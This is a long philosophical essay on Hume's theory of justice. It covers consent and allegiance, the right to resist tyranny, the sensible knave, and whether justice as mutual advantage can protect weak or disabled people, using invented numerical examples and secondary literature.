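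This is a reasonable account of the heir, who does something definite and could refuse. It doesn't work for the peasant, who has to use the highway even to leave. Locke also concedes that living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make anyone a member of its society, which requires an express promise. Most people never make one, so on his account they are in much the same position as a foreigner passing through. Their obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of what the country provides, and it is hard to see what the word "consent" adds. The passenger on Hume's ship ought to help at the pumps in a storm because the ship will otherwise sink, not because he agreed to come.

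### What a promise would add

Hume thinks even a real promise would explain very little about why subjects must obey their government. If they must obey because they promised to, he asks why they must keep their promises. The answer has to be that people couldn't trade or deal with one another if nobody kept his word. But they also couldn't live together in a civilised society without laws and judges. The needs of society therefore support obedience directly, so the duty to obey doesn't have to rest on a promise.

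In the *Treatise*, Hume separates the interest in keeping promises from the interest in obeying magistrates. Keeping promises creates trust in everyday dealings, and obeying magistrates preserves order. He argues that large societies would have needed government even if there had never been any promises. He adds that when a subject swears allegiance, people think he has two obligations, which they would not think if his duty to obey had rested on a promise all along.

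A follower of Locke could reject this argument by denying that promises bind only because they are useful to society. He could also object that we can learn whom to obey from a promise, but not from the need for some government. Hume replies in *Of the objects of allegiance* that custom usually settles whom we should obey, much as it settles who owns long-held land. Long possession of power is the best title, and where nobody has that, present possession is enough. Hume rejects present possession as a rule for property once a society is established, but he accepts it for government because restoring a fallen government is likely to lead to war. A title can even improve after its holder has died. Many people disputed William of Orange's right to the throne, but Hume thought nobody should doubt it in 1740, when three more rulers had succeeded on the same basis.

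### Silkworms

Because one person dies and another is born every hour, Hume argues, newcomers always find other people already following rules, and a stable government requires them to conform. If each human generation died before the next appeared, as silkworms do, he supposes that each new generation might agree on a government of its own and ignore its ancestors' laws. People born into a convention, like a child learning to speak, don't have to wonder whether others will keep to it, because the others already do.

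People born later can therefore have duties under rules that neither they nor their ancestors accepted. A man who has signed nothing should still leave his neighbour's goods alone and obey the courts, because the rules requiring this now protect him and the people around him. For this reason, a rule may bind him even if it began in conquest. He may have no duty to follow a rule that no longer benefits anyone, even if his great-grandparents freely adopted it.

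Newcomers can't start from nothing because generations overlap, but that doesn't explain why they should have so little say. A country could, for example, ask all its adults to vote on the constitution every twenty years. Hume accepts that every institution must change, and is glad when the changes favour "reason, liberty, and justice". But he says no individual may make violent changes, and he thinks them dangerous even when a legislature makes them.

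Modern contract theorists mostly accept that no such contract ever existed, and ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if none of them knew their place in society. Hume's argument about promises applies here too. I can't break a promise I never made, even if I would have made it under the right conditions. And if I would have agreed to obey because I need peace and security, that need already gives me a reason to obey.

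But an imaginary agreement can also be used to test whether each person has good reason to accept the rules, as well as whether the rules are useful on the whole. Hume comes close to allowing this when he says that if people always knew their own interests, they would have submitted only to a government that they had consented to and that every member of society had fully discussed.

This matters most to someone whom the rules serve badly. Hume claims that every individual gains from justice, because without it he would fall into a solitary condition worse than the worst situation in society (T 3.2.2.22). A landless labourer in a country where a few families own all the land is probably better off than he would be alone in the woods. But he could fairly ask why he shouldn't compare his life with life under different rules about land instead. Enslaved people in Jamaica who escaped to the mountains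 formed communities there, with rules that suited them better than the plantation's.

In Hume's terms, a person who gains nothing from the rules has no natural obligation to keep them. Other people may still blame him for breaking them, because the rules serve the public and people apply them generally. But this gives him little reason to blame himself, and his position is worse still if he is too weak to enforce any claim against others.

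### When subjects may resist

Hume agrees with the contract writers that subjects may resist a tyrant, but he thinks their argument for this is bad. They say that the ruler has broken his side of a bargain. In *Of the measures of allegiance*, Hume says that people obey for the sake of security, so their natural obligation ends when a ruler's oppression becomes intolerable.

It is less obvious that the moral obligation ends too, because people often keep following a general rule after the reason for it has gone. Hume replies that the exception for tyranny is also general. People set up governments because human beings give in to temptation, and they know rulers are human. They therefore expect some rulers to become tyrants, and allow for this in their idea of obedience. As evidence, he says readers of history side with the rebels against Nero and Philip II of Spain.

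The exception is narrow. It applies only when the public interest in obedience fails "in any great degree, and in a considerable number of instances", so it gives a labourer whom the rules treat badly no right to rebel if most people do well under them. Hume elsewhere mentions self-preservation as a second ground for resistance, which might help someone in immediate danger, but he doesn't develop it.

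He is even more cautious in *Of Passive Obedience*, the companion essay of 1748, where he calls resistance "the last refuge in desperate cases". He argues that rebellion usually brings civil war, and that rulers who expect it become more violent. Assassination, which the ancients approved of, only made tyrants fiercer. Hume also thinks it foolish to keep listing the cases in which rebellion is allowed, because people are already too inclined to find them. He says in the *Treatise* that no law or philosophy can lay down exactly when resistance is lawful.

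Hume allows more resistance in countries like Britain, where the king shared power with Parliament. British law punished the king's ministers for his misdeeds but never the king, so if he protected them and took over the whole government, his subjects had no legal remedy. Hume thought it absurd to give people a share of power without letting them defend it. James II could therefore lose his throne although Hume considered him harmless in private life, while an absolute monarch might have governed in the same way without giving his subjects any right to resist. This makes more sense if the right depends on the conventions people live under as well as on how much they suffer, because James had broken rules on which his subjects relied.

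## When a single just act does harm and when cheating pays (1751)

Hume thinks a borrower must repay a loan even if the lender will put the money to bad use, though he allows subjects to resist a tyrant. At T 3.2.2.22, he imagines a good man who restores a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot". The man acts justly and deserves praise, but "the public is a real sufferer". Hume thinks such cases are common. The public gains from the whole scheme, in which nearly everyone keeps the rules, and he doesn't believe people can have its good results without the bad ones.

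In the *Enquiry*, Hume illustrates this with an old story about Cyrus, later king of Persia. As a boy, Cyrus had to assign two coats, and he gave the long one to a tall boy and the short one to a smaller boy. His tutor corrected him, because peace in society depends on "general, inflexible rules" and Cyrus had considered only what suited these two boys. The coats did fit, but if fit decided ownership, no boy could count on keeping his own coat as he grew.

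Hume also compares the good that benevolence does to a wall, which rises with every stone that anyone adds. He compares the good that justice does to a vault, an arched stone roof in which each stone would fall without the support of the others. Giving a hungry man his dinner does some good whether or not anyone else feeds him, but if I leave other people's goods alone in a town full of thieves, I become poor without doing any good.

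Sayre-McCord finds this contrast a little misleading, because kind acts go wrong too, and Hume thinks we admire a benevolent man even in a dungeon where he can help nobody. With both benevolence and justice, we approve of a type of conduct for its usual effects. But a kind act usually does good by itself, while a just act does good as part of a practice that other people keep up. The vault comparison is misleading in another way, since a real vault may collapse if someone removes a single stone, but property survives many thefts.

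### Why the rules can't bend

In the *Treatise* section *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, Hume describes two men who both claim an estate. One is my enemy, a rich, foolish bachelor. The other is my friend, a poor but sensible man with a large family. Whether I consider the public or my own feelings, I will want my friend to have the estate. People judge most things this way, by looking at the particular case and allowing exceptions. Hume argues that if they also judged property this way, their greed and partiality would soon produce "infinite confusion".

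The rules also have to be definite. Most virtues and vices shade into one another, but property doesn't come in degrees. A man who hires a horse for a day has as full a right to ride it that day as its owner has on any other. When two people take a dispute to a referee, he often finds some merit on both sides and splits the difference. A judge has to award the property to one side, even if its case is only slightly better, and Hume says that judges often decide for "the most frivolous reasons in the world". The law will even take everything from a generous man who acquired it by mistake and give it to a miser who already has more than he can use.

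Deciding each case on its merits would be better if people could do it perfectly. In *Of Justice*, Hume grants that an infinitely intelligent being governing case by case might give the most property to the most virtuous people, who would do the most good with it, but human beings are too conceited to judge merit that well.

As an invented example, suppose 100 people each lend 10 to a neighbour. Each borrower turns the 10 into 14 and owes the lender 12, so both gain 2 and each loan creates a total gain of 4. In ten cases, the lender will use the money to stir up trouble, and repaying him does the public 5 worth of harm. Nobody knows in advance which loans these will be.

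If everyone always repays, the public gains 400 from the loans and loses 50 from the trouble. If borrowers have perfect judgement, they keep the money in exactly those ten cases, and the public avoids the loss. Lenders then get 12 back nine times out of ten, an average of 10.8, so it is still worth lending 10. But suppose borrowers are biased toward themselves, and also convince themselves that they are justified in not repaying in 30 other cases, where they only need the money or dislike the lender. The average return falls to 7.2. Once lenders expect this, they stop lending, and everyone loses the gains from loans.

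| How borrowers decide | Loans they don't repay | Lender's average return on 10 | Gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repay | 0 | 12 | 350 |
| Perfect judgement | 10 | 10.8 | 400 |
| Biased judgement | 40 | 7.2 | 0, because lending stops |

The example also shows a limit of Hume's argument. Lending continues as long as borrowers repay at least five loans in six. If they made excuses in only five extra cases, lenders would still lend, and the public would do as well as it does with perfect judgement, because those five cases would only transfer money from lenders to borrowers. Hume's argument therefore requires people to be quite badly biased, or to become so once they see their neighbours making excuses. Both seem fairly likely where money is concerned.

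Hume is also wary of letting impartial judges make the exceptions, because a man who loses his case and can see no reason for it except personal favour will feel the strongest ill will toward the judge.

### Emergencies

Hume nonetheless suspends the rules in a shipwreck, a siege or a famine. The rules are useful because they preserve order, which is also why he keeps them in the miser's case, but when a whole society is about to perish from want, people have nothing worse to fear from breaking them. He even doubts that anyone would think it criminal for starving people with no legal authority to gather and divide the bread equally by force. He applies the same reasoning to war against an enemy who observes no rules of war, since one side's restraint then protects nobody.

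Allowing exceptions in emergencies seems to conflict with Hume's insistence that the rules must be inflexible. People are biased judges of emergencies as well as of merit, and a man short of money can easily persuade himself that he is desperate. But Hume's emergencies are mostly ones that everybody can recognise. The passengers all know that the ship has sunk, and nobody has to compare their characters or needs, so an exception for shipwrecks is itself a fairly definite rule.

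Hume's examples don't cover one starving man in a prosperous city. Society is in no danger there, so by Hume's reasoning the man should probably leave the baker's bread alone and hope that someone is kind to him. Hume could avoid this harsh result. Real starvation is rare in a rich city and easier to check than merit, so people could allow a starving man to take bread without making the baker's property much less secure.

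### Was Hume a rule utilitarian?

Utilitarians judge conduct by how much happiness it produces. *Act* utilitarians apply this test to each action, while *rule* utilitarians use it to choose rules and then judge actions by those rules. Hume can look like a rule utilitarian because he calls public utility the "sole origin" of justice and accepts single acts that do harm when they belong to a useful scheme.

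Tasset (2011), in *De ladrones y reglas*, defends a "tempered" version of this reading. People cooperate with those close to them from natural motives, but they need rules to cooperate with strangers, and they justify those rules by their long-run usefulness. Tasset grants that Hume was not strictly a utilitarian.

On Sayre-McCord's quite different reading, a convention creates duties of justice only if it actually exists and benefits those who take part in it. A rule utilitarian might accept a rule that ruined a few people if everyone else gained enough, and might even tell someone to follow the best possible rule when nobody else does. Sayre-McCord's Hume would reject both. The *Treatise* supports this reading, because Hume says there that every individual gains from justice and that the inventors of its rules were not aiming at the public good. The *Enquiry* is closer to Tasset's reading,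 since Hume writes there that "the good of mankind is the only object" of the laws of property.

In both books, though, Hume mostly explains why people approve of justice and says much less about how they should decide what to do. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, follows Harris in separating the two questions. She notes that if benevolence had complete control of our feelings, we would condemn the single just acts that hurt people. We approve of justice because we know that society needs it, but we may follow its rules out of honour, concern for our reputation, fear of punishment or public spirit. This seems the most natural reading of the *Enquiry*. On this reading, a judge can regret that the fool gets the estate and still award it to him.

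Utilitarians have their own objection to keeping a rule when it does harm. Suppose I *know* that my lender will use the money to start a riot, and that nobody will find out if I keep it. Keeping it would not weaken the practice of lending, and it would make the town safer. It then seems irrational to repay him merely because repaying usually does good. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this kind of attachment to rules "rule worship".

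Hume's point about bias is a good reply in nearly all real cases, since a biased borrower feels just as certain as a well-informed one. But it doesn't help if I really do know that repaying will do harm. Hume could then say that people want to lend to someone who repays without reconsidering each time. Such a person will sometimes repay when he would do better not to, but it may still be sensible to have this character. That explains why I should want to *be* such a person, but it doesn't show that I should hand money to a rioter.

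Hume would also deny that repaying is irrational. In his view, we can use reason to discover facts and find means to what we want, but not to decide what to want. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why he says it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. A borrower who understands the consequences and still wants to keep his word has made no mistake in reasoning, but the same is true if he wants to keep the money, which is a problem for Hume.

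### The sensible knave

In the *Conclusion* of the *Enquiry*, Hume asks whether people are better off for being virtuous. He thinks the answer is obvious for most virtues. Drinking too much ruins a man's health, and nobody enjoys the company of someone rude. The one possible exception he sees is justice. A "sensible knave" may think that a dishonest act will add a good deal to his fortune without noticeably damaging society. He "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions" (EPM 9.22). Pigden points out in *A 'Sensible Knave'?* that "sensible" here means roughly intelligent or level-headed.

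The knave cheats for the money, not to save the town from a riot. In the lending example, if everyone else repays and he keeps the 12 he owes, the average return falls from 12 to 11.88, and no lender will stop lending because of that. He agrees that society would collapse if everyone behaved as he does, but he knows they won't, and because he cheats in secret, he sets no bad example. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain him either, since he cheats only when he expects his partner never to find out.

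Hume first admits that it will be "a little difficult" to find an answer that convinces a man who thinks this reasoning needs one. A man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and will probably act accordingly. But honest people hate treachery too much for any profit to tempt them. They need peace of mind and a good opinion of their own conduct to be happy.

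Hume adds that honest people often have the satisfaction of seeing knaves caught. A knave plans to cheat in moderation, but he gives in to a tempting opportunity and nobody ever trusts him again. Even a knave who escapes has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The best pleasures, such as conversation, study, health and the beauties of nature, cost almost nothing.

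The argument about getting caught is weaker against a careful knave. Suppose he gains 12 each time he cheats and would lose 300 if anyone exposed him. He then gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of exposure is below 4 in 100. Hume assumes that the knave will also cheat when the risk is higher, and many knaves do. But as Pigden says, the downfall of overconfident knaves doesn't show that careful ones do badly. We also hear much more about the knaves who fail.

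Hume's remarks about cheap pleasures are weaker still. A knave can enjoy the beauty of nature as much as anyone. Hume also seems to be thinking of a man who already has enough and steals to buy luxuries, but the money may be worth much more to a man who can't afford a doctor.

That leaves peace of mind, and Pigden notices that Hume carefully limits his claims about it. Hume says that the hatred of treachery outweighs profit in "ingenuous natures", and that the honest man "who feels the importance" of integrity cherishes it. Pigden thinks the first claim comes close to the tautology that people who care more about honesty than money care more about honesty than money. He concludes that, without the rhetoric, Hume's answer to the knave is "none at all".

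Pigden also argues that Hume was too optimistic about the other virtues. Mr Elliot, in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, is greedy, two-faced and ungrateful to a friend who helped him, but he steals nothing and lives quite agreeably. Lady Catherine de Bourgh, in *Pride and Prejudice*, is appallingly rude but always has flatterers. A knave needs the good opinion only of people who can do something for him, and can treat everyone else as badly as he likes. These examples are believable, though novels aren't evidence of how often this happens.

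### Gauthier's objection and Baier's reply

Gauthier thinks that Hume's account of justice can't survive the knave. Hume had written that a theory of morals serves no useful purpose unless it can show that all the duties it recommends are also "the true interest of each individual" (EPM 9.16). The objection goes roughly like this:

1. People set up the rules of justice because each of them gained by it, and this interest is their natural obligation to keep the rules.
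2. In a large society, a person can sometimes gain more by secretly breaking a rule.
3. In those cases interest gives him no reason to be just, so the natural obligation fails.
4. Hume also held that a duty requires some motive besides the sense of duty, and there seems to be no other motive left.
5. So people who still feel bound to be just in those cases are mistaken, however useful their mistake is to everyone else.

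Baier quotes Gauthier's verdict that, if the knave is right, human society "lacks any moral foundation".

Baldwin (2004) says in *Hume's Knave and the Interests of Justice* that Gauthier and Darwall both think Hume had noticed this inconsistency by the time he wrote the *Enquiry*. But Hume had already said in 1740 that a single honest act may impoverish a man, so he can hardly have discovered in 1751 that honesty sometimes leaves a person worse off. The main difference in the *Enquiry* is that he attributes this thought to someone who intends to act on it.

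The objection works if a person's interest consists only of money, safety and other things that a knave also wants. Baier denies that this is true of people who abhor secret dishonesty.

Suppose a lender dies without leaving a record of a loan, and his heir knows nothing about it. A knave who owes the money sees a chance to gain 12. An honest borrower has the same chance, but if he took it, he would have to hide what he had done from his friends, and he would think much worse of himself. He repays because he wants to be honest, and his peace of mind comes from being honest. If peace of mind were all he wanted, a pill that made him forget the debt would do just as well.

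This is the best reply to Gauthier because it shows that such a man need not be mistaken. He can repay the money without believing that society will collapse if he keeps it, or that honesty is always profitable. Repaying is in his interest, even by Hume's demanding standard, because he cares more about his honesty than about the 12.

A knave might tell an honest man to get over his aversion to cheating, as he would get over a fear of harmless spiders picked up from his parents. But someone who fears spiders usually wishes he didn't, while an honest man is glad to be honest. Learning where his honesty came from needn't change this. Hume thinks that a man who sees how much society needs the rules will respect them more.

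The reply doesn't show that the honest man was lucky to grow up honest. Hume suggests that a man who could choose his own character would choose to be kind, because kindness is pleasant in itself and makes other people like him. This is harder to say about justice. Nobody much enjoys paying a miser, and such a man might prefer to be kind to his friends, honest when people are watching, and free to cheat when they aren't.

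Hume can say very little to someone who has never valued honesty. He can warn the man that he may get caught. He can also tell him that honest people enjoy a peace of mind he lacks, but the man has no particular reason to think he would enjoy it too. If neither point moves him, Hume can't give him any reason to repay a loan when it is safe not to. Hume can still call the man vicious, because on Hume's theory vice depends on how other people feel about someone's character when they consider it impartially, whether or not that person agrees.

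Many of Hume's contemporaries thought a moralist ought to have a better answer to the knave than Hume's. Pigden reports that William Paley and other critics criticized the passage, and that a religious believer could have threatened the knave with punishment after death, which Hume doesn't mention. But that threat works by convincing the knave that he can never cheat in secret. If he believed it, he would pay his debts but otherwise be the same man. A proof that he was irrational might change him even less, unless he cared about being rational.

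Hume thought there were few such people, but he didn't want to rely on that. In an essay on Parliament that Pigden quotes, he accepts the maxim that anyone who designs a government should suppose "every man" to be a knave, though he considers it false in fact. Tasset bases a Humean answer on this maxim, in which people gradually build institutions that make honesty advantageous where character isn't enough. Institutions can reduce the number of safe opportunities to cheat, though they can't remove them all. For example, a lender who has witnesses and a court that will listen to them depends less on his borrower's honesty.

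## Creatures too weak to resist (1751 and the later debate)

A knave has to cheat in secret, because his victims could punish him if they found out. In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a species of rational creatures who live among human beings but are so weak in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance". However badly we treated them, they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment (EPM 3.18).

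Hume thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage". But strictly speaking, we would be under no restraint of justice toward them, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would keep their possessions only by our permission and would have to give up anything we wanted at once. Only our kindness would limit what we did to them. Hume denies that this relationship is a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

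In this case, as in others, Hume changes one condition of human life to see whether justice would survive. He argues that it wouldn't, because it would be useless. He says that "no inconvenience" results from using such complete power, so those who have it would gain nothing by restraining themselves. The creatures would suffer great inconvenience, but Hume doesn't count it. Since he calls public utility the sole origin of justice, he must be thinking of a public that doesn't include them.

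### Animals, Indians and women

Hume says that humans are "plainly" in this position with regard to animals, and leaves it to others to decide how far animals possess reason. He says only that Europeans' great superiority over the "barbarous Indians" tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and made them throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In many nations, he adds, men have also reduced women to something like slavery and made them incapable of owning property. Men acting together are strong enough everywhere to maintain this, but Hume thinks women can usually use their social skill and charm to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society.

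The word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans were mistaken about their power. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points out that Hume doesn't explain why their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. One explanation, on Hume's own principles, is that the peoples of North America could both resist and trade, since they fought the colonists, made treaties with them and sold them furs. But if their claim to justice rested on this, it would have shrunk as they grew weaker. Colonists who had killed most of their neighbours and disarmed the rest would then have done the survivors no injustice by taking their land.

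Hume is also too optimistic about women's position. A woman who charms her husband gets what he chooses to give her, which is closer to having permission to use things than to owning them. In England in Hume's time, a woman who married lost control of most of her property to her husband.

### What the strong can gain from an agreement

An invented example shows why power matters so much here. Suppose two groups can produce 10 by working together. If they can't agree, the weaker group can leave and work alone, and then the stronger group gets 4 and the weaker group gets 2. Together they produce 4 more than they would apart, so both gain from any agreement that gives each of them some of that 4. If they split it equally, the stronger group ends up with 6 and the weaker group with 4.

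If the weaker group can neither leave nor resist, the stronger group can order it to work and then take all 10. No agreement could give the stronger group more, and any concession would leave it with less.

Most real cases are in between. If the weaker group can't leave but can work slowly and break tools, forced labour might yield only 9. The stronger group then has a reason to offer something, though not much.

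| What the weaker group can do | Stronger group without agreement | Weaker group without agreement | Left to bargain over | Result of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Spoil the work | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 and 0.5 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 and 0 |

The weaker group does equally useful work in all three cases, but its share falls from 4 to 0 as it loses the power to withhold that work. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes Rawls's complaint that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. The complaint applies to the second row as much as to the third.

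### What Hume was claiming

Gauthier and the British philosopher Brian Barry read Hume as a theorist of *justice as mutual advantage*, the view that duties of justice hold only among those who each gain from the others' restraint. Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta*, explains the appeal of this view with an example. If some people grow tomatoes together and an outsider asks for a few, handing them over would be generous, but justice doesn't require it.

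The view has much harsher consequences than this, and Gauthier accepted them in his own theory. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Hume's remarks about weak creatures are the best evidence that he held a similar view, because in them he asks only whether justice would be useful to the strong.

Salter (2012), in *Hume and mutual advantage*, argues that Hume used mutual advantage only to explain how property and promising began. On this reading, Hume treated the scope of justice as a separate question, so his theory doesn't exclude disabled people or excuse Europeans for seizing the land of defenceless peoples. This reading fits the *Treatise* well, where Hume says that general rules extend beyond the cases that gave rise to them. It is harder to reconcile with EPM 3.18, where he decides who is within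 the scope of justice by asking whether justice would be of any use.

In *The Circumstances of Justice* (2010), Hope also denies that Hume made mutual advantage a condition of justice. According to Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (2015), Hope thinks Hume mentions equality of power to emphasise that human beings depend on one another. Hope also notes that Hume writes of another *species*, which suggests he didn't think any human beings were so unequal. Hume's next example supports the point about dependence. He imagines beings who can each survive and reproduce alone, and says they would be incapable of justice too (EPM 3.20). They might all be equally strong, but they would have no reason to deal with one another.

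Still, depending on others isn't enough to give a group a reason to bargain with them. In the example with numbers, the stronger group depends heavily on the weaker group it commands, since it would get only 4 without their labour. But the weaker group can't withhold that labour, so the stronger group has no reason to bargain.

Sugden, an economist who has developed Hume's theory himself, thinks critics misunderstand what kind of theory it is. He reads Hume as offering a psychological explanation of why people feel bound by certain rules, which they happen to call rules of justice. A father's duty to care for his children has a different cause from a borrower's duty to repay a loan, but it may be just as strict. Sugden adds that the law required British parishes to support the destitute out of local taxes, so Hume may not have thought of helping the poor as optional.

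Cruise makes a similar distinction in *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*. Duties of justice last only while others do their part, but my duty to save a child drowning in a shallow pond doesn't depend on any convention or on what the child could do for me.

This makes Hume's remarks somewhat less troubling, because it can be very wrong to hurt a creature that has no claims of justice. But Sugden deliberately relies on the *Treatise*, which he considers the deeper book, and the weak creatures appear only in the *Enquiry*. Even if Hume was only explaining how people come to feel bound, his explanation implies that powerful people are unlikely to develop a sense of justice toward anyone whose resentment can't affect them.

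### Making resentment felt

Annette Baier thought that Hume wrote these paragraphs with women in mind. In the *Treatise*, he had explained that society demands chastity of women because men will not support children unless they are sure of being the fathers. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, suggests that this left him with the question of whether women were parties to a convention that restricted them so heavily, or whether men had made it without them.

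Baier also points out that the weak creatures have something like a social life with their masters, since they take orders, hand over their goods and resent their treatment. People can have rights under rules they had no part in making, as children do. On the charitable reading, she thinks, the weak can't *rely* on conventions that serve the interests of the strong, although such conventions might happen to protect them.

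Vaccari also reports Baier's argument that people who are powerless on their own may be able to join together and make their resentment felt, especially when their masters can't do without them. A landowner can dismiss one resentful labourer, but he will have to listen if all of them stop work at harvest time. Hume says that justice spreads from a single family to several families, and then to separate societies that trade, as people have more to do with one another (EPM 3.21).

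This is a plausible account of how servants, women and colonised peoples could win rights. It doesn't help a baby or a cow, because neither can organise. It also implies that people acquire claims of justice only once they can cause trouble. On this view, their earlier treatment could be called cruel but not unjust. I suspect most people who have won their rights would say they had been entitled to them all along.

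### How much humanity protects

Hume explained property by arguing that kindness to strangers is too weak to control greed. Yet kindness is all he offers the weak creatures, who need protection more than anyone else. His own example is discouraging, since he says that Europeans in America threw off humanity along with justice.

Zagorac describes humanity, in Hume's sense, as a disinterested preference for the well-being of others. Sympathy can arouse it on behalf of anyone, including animals, but people mostly act on it for their family and friends, and not always even for them. Zagorac argues that, apart from the duties of parents and of the rich, Hume largely lets the strong decide how much to do for others.

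The strong also decide what kind of help to give. "Gentle usage" means treating the weak considerately while leaving them weak, so a slave owner could practise it without freeing anyone. In another example, which Zagorac borrows from the philosopher Michael Ridge, people on an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The beings could live just as well on another planet, but they refuse to leave, so the visitors move them by force. The visitors mean well and may even be right, but Hume's idea of humanity doesn't require them to take the refusal seriously. If the beings had rights, the visitors would need a much better reason to overrule them.

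Hume could reply that the weak need not rely only on each person's humanity, because people who hate cruelty can make rules against it and punish one another for breaking them. The British Parliament made such a rule for cattle in 1822, although the cattle could neither demand it nor offer anything in return. This would be a convention among the strong that protects the weak, and it is less fragile than individual kindness because people who feel no pity still have to fear punishment. But it depends on enough of the strong caring about the weak in the first place.

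### Disability and dependence

Barry pointed out that human beings could be in the weak creatures' place if they met a species with far more advanced technology, and people now raise the same worry about AI. If more powerful beings took everything we had, Hume's account would let us call them unkind but not unjust, which would be too weak a criticism.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum was more concerned with real people. As Vaccari explains, she objects that on Hume's theory people of roughly equal strength make the rules for their own benefit, which leaves disabled people and animals at their mercy. Everyone is helpless in infancy, many are again in old age, and some people have severe disabilities all their lives. Philosophers call this the *Vulnerability Objection*: a theory that denies such people all the benefits of justice isn't a theory of justice.

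One reply is that these people contribute more than the objection supposes. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, examines several versions of it:

- Many disabilities depend on how a society arranges things. Someone who can't walk may be unable to work in a building full of stairs, but perfectly able to work in one with ramps.
- A person who can't do one kind of work may be very good at another, as the physicist Stephen Hawking was.
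- Disabled people can contribute by trusting others, which helps to create a climate of trust that benefits everyone. Eriksson attributes this suggestion to Francis and Silvers (2005), in *Justice through trust*.
- Dependent people can give love and care to those who support them.

The first two points are true and important, but they bring in only people whose contribution is worth more to others than it costs to make possible. Ramps are cheap, but completely redesigning working life might not be. Eriksson answers the third point by saying that nobody needs to be disabled to trust people. The fourth would make a person's food depend on whether he could make someone else feel loved, so a helpless person with a difficult temper or no family left would get nothing.

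Others count obeying the law as a contribution, since nearly anyone can refrain from theft and violence. But if a man is too disabled to hurt anybody, self-interested people have no reason to offer him anything in return for his restraint, and if they offer him only peace, he may still starve.

### Vanderschraaf's model

Vanderschraaf (2011) offers a different reply in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*. He argues that the objection relies on a *Contribution Requirement*, the assumption that only people who contribute to the gains from cooperation can claim a share. He says a theory of mutual advantage can do without this assumption as long as everyone who does contribute is better off than they would be without any rules.

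He supports this with a model in which people meet in pairs, round after round. In each pair, one person, the provider, produces a good and offers the other, the recipient, a share of it. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider could safely keep everything. People change roles at random, and everyone is sometimes inactive.

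The community shares with inactive recipients because anyone who offers an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Innocent providers then offer the guilty person nothing, and active recipients reject whatever he offers.

To see how this works, suppose that the good is worth 10, that everyone is the provider half the time, and that one in five of the recipients a provider meets is inactive. An innocent person gets 5 in every round. A provider who keeps everything from an inactive partner gets 10, which is 5 more than he would have had. After that, he profits only when he is the provider and again meets someone inactive. This happens in one round out of ten, so he averages 1 per round instead of 5. If *d* is again the weight he gives to the next round compared with this one, he does better to share when

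4*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, which means *d* ≥ 5/9.

Someone who is inactive all his life never makes a mean offer, so he is always innocent and also gets half under the rule. Vanderschraaf therefore proves that self-interested people can maintain a practice of sharing with someone who can never repay them. He also considers an unlucky provider who meets only inactive recipients. Eriksson reports that even this provider does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active people, if he is inactive himself more than about 29% of the time.

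The weakness of this reply is that self-interested people could do better still by leaving out those who are *always* inactive. Suppose that eight people can work and two never can. Each of the eight would produce 6 alone, but together they would produce 80. If they share it equally among all ten, everyone gets 8, which is more than a worker would produce alone. If they share it only among themselves, they get 10 each. They could still look after any of the eight who fell ill, so they would be just as well insured. Eriksson objects that rational egoists would therefore exclude the other two, and that Vanderschraaf gives them no reason to punish one another for doing so.

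It is usually easy to tell who is permanently unable to work, and this weakens his reply. If nobody could tell, people could not exclude the permanently disabled without also excluding those who would recover.

The punishments also cannot settle who ought to get a share because, as Eriksson says, almost any behaviour can survive among self-interested people if the punishments are right. A community could equally well punish its members for *helping* the disabled, or for failing to leave half their goods at a temple. Vanderschraaf recognises part of this difficulty. He writes that without the Contribution Requirement, justice might extend to embryos and some nonhuman creatures, and he concludes that the real danger for the theory is that it will include too much.

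Van Schoelandt separates three objections that are easy to confuse. A critic might say that mutual advantage *cannot* protect the vulnerable, does not *guarantee* their protection, or *probably* won't protect them. Vanderschraaf uses his model to answer only the first. Van Schoelandt accepts that no theory of this kind can guarantee protection, so its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. The third objection seems to me the most serious, and defenders can't answer it with a model alone, because they also need evidence about how people actually treat those who have nothing to offer them.

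I think Sugden offers the best reply, though it gives up the claim that mutual advantage is enough on its own. He starts from a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for anyone who was sick or injured. In his model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and the others won't help him until he has contributed again. This gives each worker a selfish reason to pay. The practice remains stable even if the group treats a few people who can never pay as always in good standing.

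Sugden agrees that the workers gain nothing from these members, and that two self-interested farmers would never have begun such an arrangement with a man who couldn't help with the harvest. But once the practice exists, it is a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". It would also be inhumane to refuse benefits to people who, through no fault of their own, can't contribute. The workers might therefore adopt the wider rule out of humanity and then keep it partly out of self-interest, because anyone who refused to help a disabled member would lose his own protection.

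This requires much less humanity than relying on kindness every time someone falls ill. The workers have to be humane enough to adopt the rule and keep it, but a mean worker will still pay on a day when he feels no pity. Hume could then say that the convention makes a disabled member's share his own, and that anyone who withheld it would be unjust as well as unkind. But if the other workers later agreed to drop the disabled member from the scheme, he could not stop them.

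## Objections to the conventional account of promising (1788 to today)

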